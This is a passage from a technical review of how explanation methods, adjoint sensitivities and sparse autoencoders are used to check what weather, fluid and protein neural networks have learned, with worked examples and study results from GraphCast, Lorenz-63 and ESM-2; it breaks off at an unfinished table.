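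Bommer and colleagues rescaled each score so that a random map gets 0 and a perfect map gets 1. For the fully connected network, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and the basic LRP rule were the most faithful, with scores of up to 0.6. The gradient and its variants scored lower on faithfulness, but their maps changed more when the researchers randomised the network's weights. For the convolutional network, the composite LRP rule was less faithful than the basic one, although it had come closest to the correct explanation on the circles and squares. The correct explanation there was uniform within each shape, which may have favoured a rule that produces smooth maps.

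Some scores designed for photographs worked poorly on this task. One rates an explanation method higher when its map for the predicted class differs from its map for a random class. Cats and cars look different, but the 1990s and 2000s have nearly the same climate, so even a faithful method may give similar maps for the two decades.

Bommer and colleagues recommend that scientists decide which properties matter for their task, then rank the methods on those. For the fully connected network they chose the basic LRP rule, and concluded from its map that the network depended heavily on a patch of cooling in the North Atlantic. Their other results make this conclusion less certain, because no method concentrated its highest scores in that region and Deep SHAP gave some areas the opposite sign for the same year. The method that scores best on average can still be wrong about a particular region.

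### Robustness near a tipping point

Robustness scores measure how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. One version takes the largest ratio over many small changes $\delta$:

$$\max_{\delta} \frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x + \delta) \rVert}{\lVert \delta \rVert},$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the heatmap for input $x$. Lower values count as better. This makes sense for a photograph, since faint noise shouldn't change the reason for calling something a cat. On the climate maps, all methods applied to the fully connected network had high robustness scores, between 0.85 and 0.93, so the scores hardly helped to choose between them.

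Bommer and colleagues explain that a small change in the input should ideally cause only a small change in the prediction, and therefore in the explanation. This fails near a tipping point, a threshold beyond which a small push moves a system into a different state. Suppose an ice cap survives 1.9 °C of warming almost intact but disappears at 2.1 °C, and a network has learned this correctly. The network's sensitivity to temperature is near zero at 1.9 °C and 2.1 °C but very large around 2 °C. A method that gave similar sensitivities at all three temperatures, as SmoothGrad can because it averages, would get a better robustness score but hide the threshold.

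Tětková and colleagues used a measure that partly avoids the problem. They changed the images gradually, for example by rotating or brightening them, and divided the stability of the explanation by the stability of the prediction. An explanation can therefore change without lowering its score if the prediction also changes sharply.

The ratio still penalises a correct explanation when the reason changes but the prediction doesn't. Suppose a crop's yield depends on the scarcer of water and nitrogen, so that $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$. The predicted yield is 1.00 at both $(1.00, 1.01)$ and $(1.01, 1.00)$. As before, Integrated Gradients credits only the smaller input, so the credit switches from water to nitrogen, while the Shapley values stay evenly split. Shapley values would get the better robustness score, but a farmer deciding whether to irrigate or fertilise needs to know which one is limiting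 the crop.

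## Comparing a network's sensitivities with the equations of physics

Scores calculated from a network alone cannot show whether it has learned the right physics. A network's sensitivities can be checked against an outside standard, because weather forecasters were computing the same quantity from physical equations long before neural networks made forecasts.

### The gradient of a forecast

Suppose a model $\mathcal M$ turns tonight's atmosphere $x_0$ into tomorrow's, $x_1 = \mathcal M(x_0)$. A small change $\delta x_0$ in the starting state changes the forecast by approximately

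$$\delta x_1 = J\,\delta x_0 ,$$

where $J$, the Jacobian, is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. A program that computes this product is a tangent-linear model. It shows where a given change would spread. Forecasters often have the opposite question, such as which parts of tonight's atmosphere will affect tomorrow's wind over the Bay of Biscay. If $q$ is that wind and $g$ is its derivative with respect to tomorrow's state, the sensitivities to tonight's state are

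$$\frac{\partial q}{\partial x_0} = J^{\mathsf T} g .$$

The adjoint program computes them by stepping the linearised equations backwards in time, and one run gives the sensitivity of $q$ to every input. With only a tangent-linear model, a forecaster would need a separate run for each input. Each run takes about 1.5 times as much computation as an ordinary forecast, according to Chrust's *TL & AD Models for 4D-Var*, a lecture for a training course at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

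Backpropagation through a neural network performs the same multiplication by $J^{\mathsf T}$. The kind of gradient map that Simonyan and colleagues drew for photographs is therefore an adjoint sensitivity when it is computed for a forecasting network. Building an adjoint for a physics-based model takes specialists a great deal of work, and many adjoints leave out clouds and convection because these are hard to linearise. For a neural network, the training software already computes gradients.

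Physics also gives a rough idea of what a sensitivity map should look like. If a steady west wind carries air 500 kilometres overnight, tomorrow morning's temperature in a town depends mainly on tonight's temperature 500 kilometres to the west. A map that peaks over the town would be wrong, even if the forecast were accurate.

This comparison tests the network's learned response, unlike the benchmarks with known contributions. A network's gradient is exactly its response to very small changes, so if it differs from an accurate adjoint, the network has learned the wrong response.

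### Close values, different slopes

A network can predict almost perfectly and still have the wrong sensitivities. Suppose the true relationship is

$$f(x) = x^2 + 0.01\,\sin(100x)$$

and a surrogate has learned $\hat f(x) = x^2$. The two never differ by more than 0.01. But the true slope is $2x + \cos(100x)$ and the surrogate's is $2x$, so at $x = 0$ the slopes are 1 and 0. At $x = 0.031$ they even have opposite signs, −0.94 and 0.06.

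Whether this matters depends on the size of the change. If $x$ rises from 0 to 0.5, the true function rises by 0.247 and the surrogate by 0.25. If $x$ rises from 0 to 0.01, the true function rises by 0.0085 and the surrogate by 0.0001, which is too small by a factor of 85.

Training usually penalizes only errors in a forecasting network's predicted values, which constrains its sensitivities only indirectly. The constraint is even weaker when inputs are linked, as wind and pressure are, because the training data provide little information about the effect of changing one alone. The physical equations do determine that effect.

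### Three references for the Lorenz-63 system

Higgs and colleagues compared seven explanation methods with references calculated from the Lorenz-63 equations:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \sigma(y-x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(\rho - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \beta z,$$

with $\sigma = 10$, $\rho = 28$ and $\beta = 8/3$. The state circles in one wing, or lobe, of the butterfly-shaped set for a while and then crosses to the other. Small changes within a lobe usually stay small, but near the centre they can decide which lobe the state enters next.

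The team trained a network with three hidden layers to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead, or 25 steps of the numerical solver. On held-out data it explained 99.99% of the variance ($R^2 = 0.9999$). The exact sensitivities come from the linearised equations, which describe how a small change grows:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\begin{pmatrix}\delta x\\ \delta y\\ \delta z\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-\sigma & \sigma & 0\\ \rho - z & -1 & -x\\ y & x & -\beta\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\delta x\\ \delta y\\ \delta z\end{pmatrix}.$$

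Following this over the 25 steps gives a Jacobian of nine numbers, one for each pair of input and forecast variables. The team then replaced the network's gradient with this Jacobian in the formulas of the explanation methods. Below, $u_i$ is an input variable and $u_i'$ is its reference value.

| Reference from the equations | Score of input $i$ for output $j$ | Methods it matches |
|---|---|---|
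| Plain derivative | $J_{ji}$ | Gradient |
| Derivative weighted by the state | $u_i\,J_{ji}$ | Input×Gradient and LRP |
| Derivative averaged along a path | $(u_i - u_i')\int_0^1 J_{ji}\,d\alpha$ | Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values |

None of the three references is computed using the network. Forecasters have long used the plain derivative, but Higgs and colleagues believe the other two are new. Each reference is the correct standard only for methods meant to estimate the same quantity.

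The team compared methods and references at 500 states, which gives 4,500 scores per method. Matched pairs agreed on the sign of a score 90–100% of the time and mismatched pairs 65–76%, compared with about half for random signs. The correlation between the sizes of the scores separated the groups better, at 0.86–0.99 for matched pairs and 0.19–0.33 for mismatched ones. The exception was the LRP rule that passes back only positive contributions. It gave different results from the rest of its family, as it had on the artificial sea-temperature maps.

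Higgs and colleagues attribute the fairly high sign agreement of mismatched pairs to the Lorenz equations, which they say fix the sign of each sensitivity. This can't be the whole reason, because reversing the signs of $x$ and $y$ together turns one lobe into the other and leaves the equations unchanged, but reverses four of the nine sensitivities.

The groups also depend on the reference input. The Shapley values above used the mean state for missing variables. When the replacements instead came from real states close to the one being explained, the pattern of importance resembled the gradient's. With a nearby reference, Shapley values measure the effect of small, realistic changes, which is nearly what a derivative measures.

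### Better forecasts, worse sensitivities

The team also examined where on the butterfly the explanations came closest to the physics. For each state, they computed the ratio of the true Jacobian's largest stretching factor to its smallest, which measures how unevenly it stretches small changes. The ratio is high in the corridor between the lobes, where changes in one direction grow quickly while changes in other directions shrink.

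For six of the seven methods, the distance from the matched reference fell as this ratio rose, with rank correlations between −0.46 and −0.80. The forecast error rose weakly with the ratio (0.23). The explanations therefore agreed least with physics in the lobes, where the network forecast best.

Higgs and colleagues' explanation is that errors grow slowly in the lobes, so networks with many different wrong Jacobians could forecast well there. In the corridor, a network that misjudges the direction in which errors grow quickly will soon forecast badly, so the network has to learn that direction correctly during training.

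The measure may contribute to the result because it compares the directions of the two Jacobians and ignores their overall size. When one direction of growth dominates the Jacobian, a network that has learned this direction scores well even if the other entries are poor. In the lobes, more of the entries have to be right for a network to score well. The comparison still shows that a low forecast error is weak evidence of correct sensitivities, but it does not show that accurate forecasts make the sensitivities worse.

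Lorenz-63 is also an unusually favourable test case. It has three variables, the equations are exact, and the network had 128,000 consecutive states to learn from. A weather model has millions of variables, and its adjoint only approximates the real atmosphere.

### Four networks that forecast the same convection

In *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) ran the test on a whole field. They simulated a two-dimensional layer of fluid heated from below and cooled from above, in which warm plumes rise and cool ones sink. The simulator ran on a grid of 128 by 64 points, and its software could generate an adjoint of the same discrete equations, so the networks and the reference shared physics, grid and variables.

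The team trained four networks with the same loss and optimiser on 50 simulated runs and tested them on another 20. The Fourier neural operator and its adaptive variant, AFNO, mix information through a field's wave components. The Swin Transformer compares patches of the field within shifting windows, and IFactFormer-RB applies attention along one axis of the grid at a time.

Each network forecast 100 steps ahead by reusing its own output. The average relative error stayed below about 0.12 for all four and below 0.06 for IFactFormer-RB. To compare sensitivities, the team chose the mean temperature in a small box at step 20 and computed its derivative with respect to the temperature and velocity fields at earlier times. With $\hat g$ as the network's sensitivity and $g$ as the adjoint's, the error and the cosine similarity are

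$$E = \frac{\lVert \hat g - g \rVert}{\lVert g \rVert}, \qquad C = \frac{\langle \hat g, g\rangle}{\lVert \hat g\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert}.$$

An $E$ of 0 means a perfect match. $C$ compares only the patterns and is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Network | Rank by forecast error | Sensitivity error $E$ | Cosine similarity $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | about 0.6 | about 0.8 |
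| Swin Transformer | 2 | close to 2 | about 0.3 |
| AFNO | 3 | about 1.4 | about 0.5 |
| Fourier neural operator | 4 | close to 2 | about 0.3 |

A map showing zero sensitivity everywhere would have an error of exactly 1. Three of the four networks had errors above 1, although all four forecast well.

The adjoint's map was a continuous band that lay upstream at early times and contracted towards the box as the forecast approached step 20. In the Swin Transformer's map, the band was broken into patches of mixed sign, with exaggerated values near the box, although the model's forecasts over the same 20 steps were nearly as accurate as those of IFactFormer-RB.

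An adjoint is only valid for small changes, so its disagreement with the networks' gradients might not have mattered for changes of realistic size. The team therefore added perturbations of various sizes to the starting state and ran both the simulator and the networks. The adjoint predicted the simulator's response well for all but the largest perturbations, and each network's gradient predicted that network's own response well. The disagreement arose because the networks responded differently from the simulated fluid. The Swin Transformer would therefore give wrong estimates of how an error in the measured starting state spreads.

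The best forecaster also had the best sensitivities, and the worst forecaster had some of the worst, so the results do not show that forecast error and sensitivity error are unrelated. Only the Swin Transformer clearly broke this pattern, and four networks are too few to estimate how often this happens. The team suggests that the differences come from the architectures, but regards this as a hypothesis because the networks also differ in other ways, such as their number of parameters.

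### El Niño, where no adjoint was available

In the second part of the study, Chen and colleagues studied an existing network, CTEFNet, which makes useful predictions of El Niño up to 20 months ahead. It receives 12 months of nine ocean and atmosphere fields and predicts an index of sea temperature in the central and eastern tropical Pacific. Because the team had no trusted adjoint for this task, they checked the network's sensitivities indirectly in three ways, for 11 El Niño events between 1980 and 2021.

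First, they kept only the grid points where the average sensitivity differed significantly from zero, and repeated the calculation leaving out one event at a time. The pattern remained, even without the strongest events. Next, they changed sea temperature and wind stress together in three ocean regions, following patterns from real events. The network's response closely matched the response calculated from its gradient.

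Finally, they compared the pattern with what oceanographers know. About nine months before an event, the predicted index became sensitive to warmth in the eastern Pacific and to westerly wind stress. This fits the Bjerknes feedback, in which warm water in the east weakens the trade winds and the weaker winds let more warm water move east. Cooler water in the tropical North Atlantic also raised the prediction, which agrees with earlier research.

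Of these checks, only the comparison with known dynamics addresses whether the network learned the right physics, and it relies on expert judgement. Chen and colleagues accordingly describe the result as consistent with established dynamics, not as direct validation. The test with larger changes compares a network with itself, so all four convection networks would have passed it, including the two with cosine similarities of 0.3. Consistency across events does not rule out a wrong dependency either, because a network that had learned one would probably show it in every event.

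### A storm with a close match

The evidence on global weather networks is mixed. The most encouraging result comes from *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues, 2025), a study of the European storm Xynthia. An earlier study had used the adjoint of COAMPS, a physics-based model, to compute how sensitive the storm's kinetic energy over the Bay of Biscay was to atmospheric conditions 36 hours earlier. Baño-Medina and colleagues computed the same sensitivities by backpropagation through a spherical Fourier neural operator, a network that forecasts global weather.

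In both models, the energy depended most on a filament of moisture about 40 kilometres wide, inside a long band of moist air west of the Azores. The wind sensitivities also had the same S-shaped structure off Portugal. When the team used the gradient to build a perturbation and added it to the starting state, the forecast storm strengthened, and when they subtracted it, the storm weakened by a similar amount.

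The network's maps were coarser and had lower peaks than the adjoint's. They also showed a sensitivity high in the atmosphere that the team could not explain physically and thought might be spurious.

The team judged the match by eye, so it is less precise than it sounds. The models also started from different data, used different grids and defined kinetic energy slightly differently, and some of the moisture variables were only roughly equivalent. The comparison covers only one storm, Xynthia, which was in the network's training data. The team considers memorisation unlikely because Xynthia appeared in only 0.01% of the samples.

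### Two models with spurious sensitivities

Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*. They compared the sensitivities of two models with those from the adjoint of MPAS-A, a physics-based model. The first was GraphCast, Google DeepMind's graph neural network for global forecasting. The second was NeuralGCM, which solves the equations of air flow with a conventional program and uses neural networks for processes such as cloud formation.

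The team first checked their derivatives, so that they could attribute any strange sensitivity to the network and not to a computational error. A tangent-linear model and its adjoint must satisfy $\langle J\,\delta x, \lambda\rangle = \langle \delta x, J^{\mathsf T}\lambda\rangle$ for any $\delta x$ and $\lambda$, and for GraphCast the two sides agreed to 15 digits.

They then changed the west–east wind at a single point in the core of a jet stream and followed the change for six hours. In MPAS-A, the change moved downstream as a wave. GraphCast also produced a wave, but a strong signal stayed at the original point, where MPAS-A had none.

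The adjoint calculation ran backward from the temperature at that point to the state six hours earlier. In MPAS-A, that temperature was sensitive to temperatures upstream. In GraphCast, it was sensitive to temperature only at the point itself, which is the error in the example of the town and the west wind. GraphCast's sensitivities to wind did extend upstream, with more noise, and its sensitivities to humidity were about ten times stronger than MPAS-A's. NeuralGCM had realistic upstream patterns but noise at various heights, which the team attributes to its neural components.

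Stiller and colleagues found a similar signal that stayed in place in a surrogate model of a drifting field, and attributed it to connections that copied the input straight to the output. GraphCast could have the same problem because it forecasts by adding a predicted change to the latest state. To move a disturbance downstream, it has to cancel the copied value. On smooth fields, where neighbouring values are nearly equal, it can forecast well without fully cancelling that value.

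The humidity result is less certain. The adjoint of MPAS-A leaves out convection and other processes too small for the grid, whereas GraphCast was trained on data that include their effects. Rising moist air releases heat as its water vapor condenses, so some of the extra sensitivity may be real.

Wrong derivatives can affect forecasts as well as explanations. Weather services use adjoints in data assimilation, which adjusts the starting state of a forecast until it fits the latest observations. *Implementation of tangent linear and adjoint models for neural networks* (Xiao, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that supplies a neural component's derivatives to the forecasting system of the China Meteorological Administration. If the derivatives were wrong, such a system would adjust the wrong part of the atmosphere.

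### Networks without a physical reference

GraphDOP, a network from ECMWF, learns directly from satellite and weather-station measurements. In *Using Data Assimilation Tools to Dissect GraphDOP*, Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues (2025) computed how its 12-hour temperature forecast for the Kerguelen Islands depended on satellite measurements. The sensitivities were small early in training, and by the end they were largest to the west, where the wind comes from. For a storm that reached Ireland in November 2022, the most influential measurements lay just west of Ireland in the 24-hour forecast and farther west in the 48- and 72-hour forecasts.

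This is the upstream shift expected from physics, but the study did not compare it with an adjoint. The architecture also limits how far information can travel in each layer, which may account for some of the locality. Laloyaux and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of the network with a physical model's dynamics is partly speculation.

As another check, Perkan, Zaplotnik and Skok (2025), in *Forecast Error Diagnostics in Neural Weather Models*, pulled their own network's forecast towards the ERA5 reconstruction of past weather in one region at each step and measured the improvement elsewhere. Correcting the tropics hardly helped the forecast for the middle latitudes, while correcting the stratosphere or the lowest layer of the atmosphere helped substantially. The gradient of the forecast error also showed almost no influence from the tropics. This agreement supports the gradient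 as a description of the network, but because both tests use the same network, it does not show that the real tropics matter so little.

### Correcting the data or the model

Researchers can also use gradients to improve a forecast once the actual weather is known. They compute how the forecast error depends on the starting state, adjust that state to reduce the error, and repeat. Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim did this with GraphCast for 732 starting times and cut the ten-day forecast error by 86% on average. Higgs and colleagues interpret the corrections as revealing biases in ERA5, which supplied the starting states.

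But a correction can also compensate for a fault in the model. Suppose the temperature is 10 °C today and 12 °C tomorrow, and a faulty model always adds 1 degree, so it predicts 11 °C. Raising today's temperature to 11 °C makes its forecast perfect, although the original measurement was right. Testing the change on a second model that correctly adds 2 degrees would reveal the mistake, because that model's forecast would go from 12 °C to 13 °C. If today's temperature had been wrongly recorded as 9 °C, changing it to 10 °C would have improved both models' forecasts.

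*Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) reports that giving GraphCast's corrected states to Pangu-Weather reduced error by at most 21%. Much of the correction therefore appears to be specific to GraphCast.

They then adjusted GraphCast itself using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a network's weights $W$ fixed and adds a small correction, $W + c\,BA$, where $c$ is a constant and $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices with few adjustable numbers. Correcting only the weights, separately for each starting date, improved the forecasts about as much as correcting only the starting state. When the researchers corrected both, a wide range of balances between the two gave similar improvements. We therefore can't tell from a better forecast which of the two was wrong, a difficulty forecasters have long had with physics-based models.

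To separate errors in the starting state from errors in GraphCast, Vonich and Hakim also tested each change to the starting state on Pangu-Weather. They kept the change only if it improved both models' forecasts, and otherwise changed only GraphCast's weights at that step. The gap between the two models' average error reductions narrowed from 64% to 10%, and GraphCast with both corrections did about as well as before.

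This supports the idea that the ungated corrections had absorbed GraphCast's errors. The narrowing is partly a product of the method, though, because the referee selected changes that helped Pangu-Weather on those same forecasts. A third model not used in the selection would give a fairer test. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather were also both trained on ERA5, which was the standard for judging the forecasts. If they share one of its errors, the referee will not detect it.

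### Why the findings may not conflict

The studies of Xynthia and GraphCast differ in almost everything that could affect the result: the network, the weather, the lead time and the adjoint. COAMPS includes clouds and a scheme for convection, but the adjoint of MPAS-A does not. The method of comparison also matters. In the convection study, AFNO located roughly the right region, so its map might have looked correct by eye, but its error was 1.4.

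The kind of perturbation may matter most. Tian and colleagues changed only the wind at one point, a change that hardly ever occurs in the training data. In a conference poster, Toedtli reports that GraphCast accurately carried forward the differences between members of an ensemble during data assimilation. Those differences combine wind, pressure and temperature in realistic proportions.

Two networks can have very different gradients and still respond identically to every realistic change, as the formulas $x_1$ and $11x_1 - 10x_2$ do when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two identical temperature columns. If we compared the networks' raw gradient maps with the equations of physics, we would judge one of them badly wrong.

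This would explain how GraphCast can do well with ensembles and badly at a single point. The spurious sensitivities are still a problem, because a scientist who reads a gradient map cell by cell relies on the single-point responses that the training data do not determine.

Penny argues in workshop slides that networks like GraphCast, which are trained to minimise squared error, learn to predict an average outcome and so suppress the small disturbances that grow in a chaotic atmosphere. Toedtli's result suggests that this suppression is not severe over the short steps of data assimilation, but it may be severe at longer lead times.

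Researchers could settle much of this by testing several networks on the same storms, with the same target quantity, and reporting numerical scores. They should include at least two physics-based adjoints, because the disagreement between the adjoints would show how close a match to expect from a network. They should also test single-point changes and realistic ensemble differences. A network that failed only on the single-point changes would still be usable for realistic perturbations, but its gradient maps would need grouping or smoothing before interpretation.

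### Training on derivatives

If training on values leaves the slopes loose, an obvious remedy is to train on the slopes as well:

$$\text{loss} = \big(\hat f(x) - f(x)\big)^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \nabla \hat f(x) - \nabla f(x) \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. In the example with the ripple, the surrogate's average squared error is 0.00005 in value and 0.5 in slope. The slope error is 10,000 times larger, so training could no longer ignore it.

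Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which derivative information improved both a network's fit and its later uses. They did not try it on their convection networks, and they leave open whether it would improve the sensitivities without worsening the forecasts.

Training a network to match the correct derivatives is practical only where someone can supply them. For a surrogate, the simulator's adjoint can supply them, but the full Jacobian is far too large to use. The convection model has 24,576 input values and as many outputs, so one Jacobian contains about 600 million numbers. Training would have to use a few adjoint runs per example, each for one target quantity, or pairs of simulator runs with slightly different starting states.

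ERA5 records one sequence of weather and contains no derivatives, so the derivatives used to train a network would have to come from a physics-based model. The network could then inherit that model's omissions, such as the missing convection in the adjoint of MPAS-A. The adjoint would also no longer be an independent check on the training cases, so researchers would need to hold back some storms and target quantities to test whether the network had learned the physics or only the examples.

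## Looking inside models trained on scientific data

An adjoint can show that a weather network responds wrongly to a change in wind, but not how the network computes its forecast. A heatmap can mark a storm without showing whether the network responded to the pressure there, the moisture or just the latitude. Scoring expert-defined units such as Q events makes a heatmap easier to read, but the map still describes only the input. Some researchers therefore study the activity inside the network.

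Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Under this explanation, each concept corresponds to a direction, a particular combination of many neurons, and the task is to find these directions.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to copy the internal activity of the first. In GraphCast, the activity at one location in one layer is a list $v$ of 512 numbers. The autoencoder rewrites it as a much longer list $\alpha$ of feature values, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original:

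$$\alpha = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(v - b)\big), \qquad \hat v = W_{\text{dec}}\,\alpha + b .$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the offset $b$ to minimize the squared error $\lVert v - \hat v\rVert^2$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. The top-k rule keeps the $k$ largest feature values and sets the rest to zero. Other versions use a penalty on the sum of the feature values instead of a fixed limit.

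Suppose a layer has two neurons with activities 3 and 4, and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder takes the dot product of the activity with each direction, the feature values are 3, 4 and 5. With $k = 1$, the encoder keeps only the largest value, 5. Since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), this single feature reconstructs the activity of both neurons exactly.

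Researchers hope that limiting the number of active features will force each one to specialise. A cyclone covers only a few places on the globe, so a dedicated feature would be an efficient way to describe it. But the training goal rewards accurate copying, not features that a person would recognise.

### Giving a feature a name

In a language model, people can name a feature by reading the text that activates it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe an automated version in which a language model compares texts that activate the feature strongly with texts that do not, then generates a description of what the first group shares, such as "Arabic text". A second step tests how well the description agrees with the feature's values on a set of texts.

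A feature in a model of a fluid is a map of numbers that changes over time, and a researcher can interpret it only by matching it to a measured quantity, a labelled event or a known cycle. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, add that specialists disagree about what counts as a coherent structure in a flow. Some define it by how material moves together, others by how predictable or compressible the motion is.

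### A cyclone feature in GraphCast

MacMillan and Ouellette trained top-k autoencoders on the eighth of GraphCast's 16 processing layers, using 40 years of ERA5 data. Many features followed daily or seasonal cycles. One was active over dry land in the early morning, and another matched the band of heavy rain near the equator. Two followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which is neither an input nor an output of GraphCast. Some were active at fixed points of GraphCast's internal mesh regardless of the weather, so they reflect the architecture.

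The sea-ice match is only a correlation, as the researchers acknowledge, and anything that follows the polar seasons will also follow the ice. A harder test would check whether the feature's activation also falls in years with unusually little ice for the date.

The researchers had labelled maps of extreme weather from 2019 to 2021. They scored each feature by how well it alone identified tropical cyclones, using the F1 score, which is high only if a detector finds most cyclones and raises few false alarms. The best of 4,096 features scored 0.48 and followed individual storms such as Hurricane Ida, while the best single neuron scored 0.01.

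They call the neuron essentially a random predictor, which is too harsh. Only about one location in 10,000 lies in a cyclone, so random guessing would score about 0.0002. A neuron that was active in every cyclone and also at 2% of all other locations would score 0.01. The feature does better because it is inactive almost everywhere outside cyclones. The features gained much less for atmospheric rivers, where a single neuron already scored 0.30. No feature matched atmospheric blocking, in which a stalled high-pressure system diverts the weather around it.

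They then altered the cyclone feature to see whether the forecast depended on it. They ran a ten-day GraphCast forecast from 28 August 2021, when Ida was strengthening quickly, and multiplied the feature by a fixed factor at every step. They also added back the part of the activity that the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, so that nothing else changed.

Raising the feature by 5% or 10% gave a stronger storm, and lowering it by 5%, 10% or 50% gave a weaker one. In all these runs the storm roughly kept its path and faded over land. Raising the feature by 50% produced a physically impossible runaway storm.

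The moderate changes also preserved the balance between wind and pressure around the eye:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{v_\theta^2}{r} + c\,v_\theta ,$$

where $v_\theta$ is the wind circling the eye at distance $r$, and $Z$, $g$ and $c$ are the height of a pressure surface, gravity and the Coriolis parameter, as before. At 50 kilometres from the eye and Ida's latitude, a wind of 50 metres per second needs a slope of about 5.5 metres per kilometre. A wind of 55 needs about 6.6, so 10% more wind requires a slope about 20% steeper. Simply scaling up every field by 10% would break the balance.

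This is much stronger evidence than the correlation, because eight more layers processed the altered activity before it became a forecast. But it does not show that the feature itself encodes the balance. MacMillan and Ouellette point out that the later layers may repair a disturbed state, in which case the test mostly measures how well GraphCast as a whole keeps its forecasts realistic. Scaling an unrelated feature by the same amount would help separate these explanations.

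### A fluid model with less consistent features

The Polymathic AI collaboration trained Walrus, a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters, on simulations of 19 kinds of system, from plasmas to ordinary fluids. In *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) trained a top-k autoencoder on one middle layer of Walrus and obtained 22,528 features. As a simple test, they chose two-dimensional shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other and roll up into vortices.

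Nobody could inspect that many features by eye, so they ranked them by enstrophy, the total squared vorticity $\omega$ (local rotation) of the flow:

$$\mathcal{E} = \int |\omega|^2\,dx .$$

For one reference simulation, they summed each feature over space at every time step and computed the rank correlation between these sums and enstrophy. The highest correlation was 0.85. They set a chance threshold of 0.30 by shuffling the enstrophy values in time 100 times. About 10% of all features exceeded it (a figure caption gives 6%), compared with about 1% expected by chance. Correlation with enstrophy therefore hardly narrows down which features matter.

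The threshold is probably too lenient. Enstrophy declines over time in this flow because dissipation outweighs supply, so any feature that also declined steadily would correlate almost perfectly with it, whatever the feature represented. Shuffling removes this trend, so a threshold based on shuffled data doesn't account for it. When the researchers repeated the ranking, apparently with enstrophy's rate of change, the best correlation fell to 0.50, barely above that test's threshold of 0.48.

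The features' roles were also unstable. At an early time step, one feature was active in the same columns in two different simulations, but the resemblance did not last. Another filled the centre of the flow throughout one simulation but appeared only in the first snapshot of a second. In a third simulation, even the top-ranked features showed no coherent pattern.

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald can't tell whether this instability comes from Walrus or from their method. Their study does not directly contradict the GraphCast result, because the two tests differ. The cyclone feature had to match labelled locations in an atmosphere that always contains similar kinds of weather, whereas the Walrus features had to match one number in a flow that changes character as it evolves. Comparing the Walrus features with vorticity location by location would be closer to the GraphCast test.

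### Matching protein features to known annotations

Biology offers a stricter test because specialists have already labelled large numbers of proteins. ESM-2 is a language model trained on protein sequences, with amino acids in place of words. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) expanded the 320 neurons in each of the model's six layers into 10,420 features. They compared these features with 433 kinds of annotation from the Swiss-Prot database, such as binding sites and structural motifs. A feature counted as a match if its F1 score exceeded 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins.

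Up to 2,548 features per layer matched an annotation, compared with at most 46 neurons. The gap is partly due to the dictionary having many more features than a layer has neurons. In the best layers, 24% of features and 14% of neurons had matches. The features also covered up to 143 kinds of annotation, compared with 15 for the neurons, which is better evidence that the features separate concepts that the neurons mix.

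The scoring rule also raises the features' scores. One feature is active on just two amino acids in a region hundreds long. Counted by amino acid, it finds 1.1% of the annotated positions. Simon and Zou count a region as found if the feature is active anywhere in it, which raises the score to 100%. This is reasonable for precise detectors, but a match then shows that the feature occurs reliably inside such regions, not that it represents the whole region.

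Swiss-Prot labels fewer than 20% of the features. Simon and Zou had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe the rest, and tested each description by how well it predicted its feature's activity on other proteins. In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), GPT-5 agents described all 16,384 features from a newer protein model. Language models will usually produce a plausible description even for a meaningless feature, so each label needs a test like Simon and Zou's.

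### Comparing with random baselines

Simon and Zou repeated their analysis on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights. No feature matched a Swiss-Prot annotation, so the matches in the trained model depend on what it learned. Hundreds of features still matched individual amino acid types, because that information is already in the input. MacMillan and Ouellette also found daily and seasonal features in a GraphCast with random weights. Those features mostly marked particular regions of the globe, while the trained network's looked more like weather. They made this comparison by eye and did not include the cyclone score.

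Comparing the trained model with a random network tests whether the features depend on training, but not whether the autoencoder found the directions that the model uses. To test that, researchers can keep the trained model and replace the learned dictionary with a random one.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested partly random autoencoders on language models. In one version, they fixed every feature's direction at random and trained only the rest of the autoencoder. In another, the directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting directions. Both versions scored almost as well as fully trained autoencoders on the standard tests. The second version still leaves considerable room for learning, since a unit-length direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its start can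 have a learned component of length 0.6 at right angles to that start (0.8² + 0.6² = 1).

In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) split AlphaEarth embeddings into features. Each embedding is a network's summary of a year of satellite images of one 10-metre pixel, stored as 64 numbers. The researchers then counted how many of 20 groups of land type, such as water or cropland, each feature could identify.

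| Model and measure | Trained dictionary | Random control |
|---|---|---|
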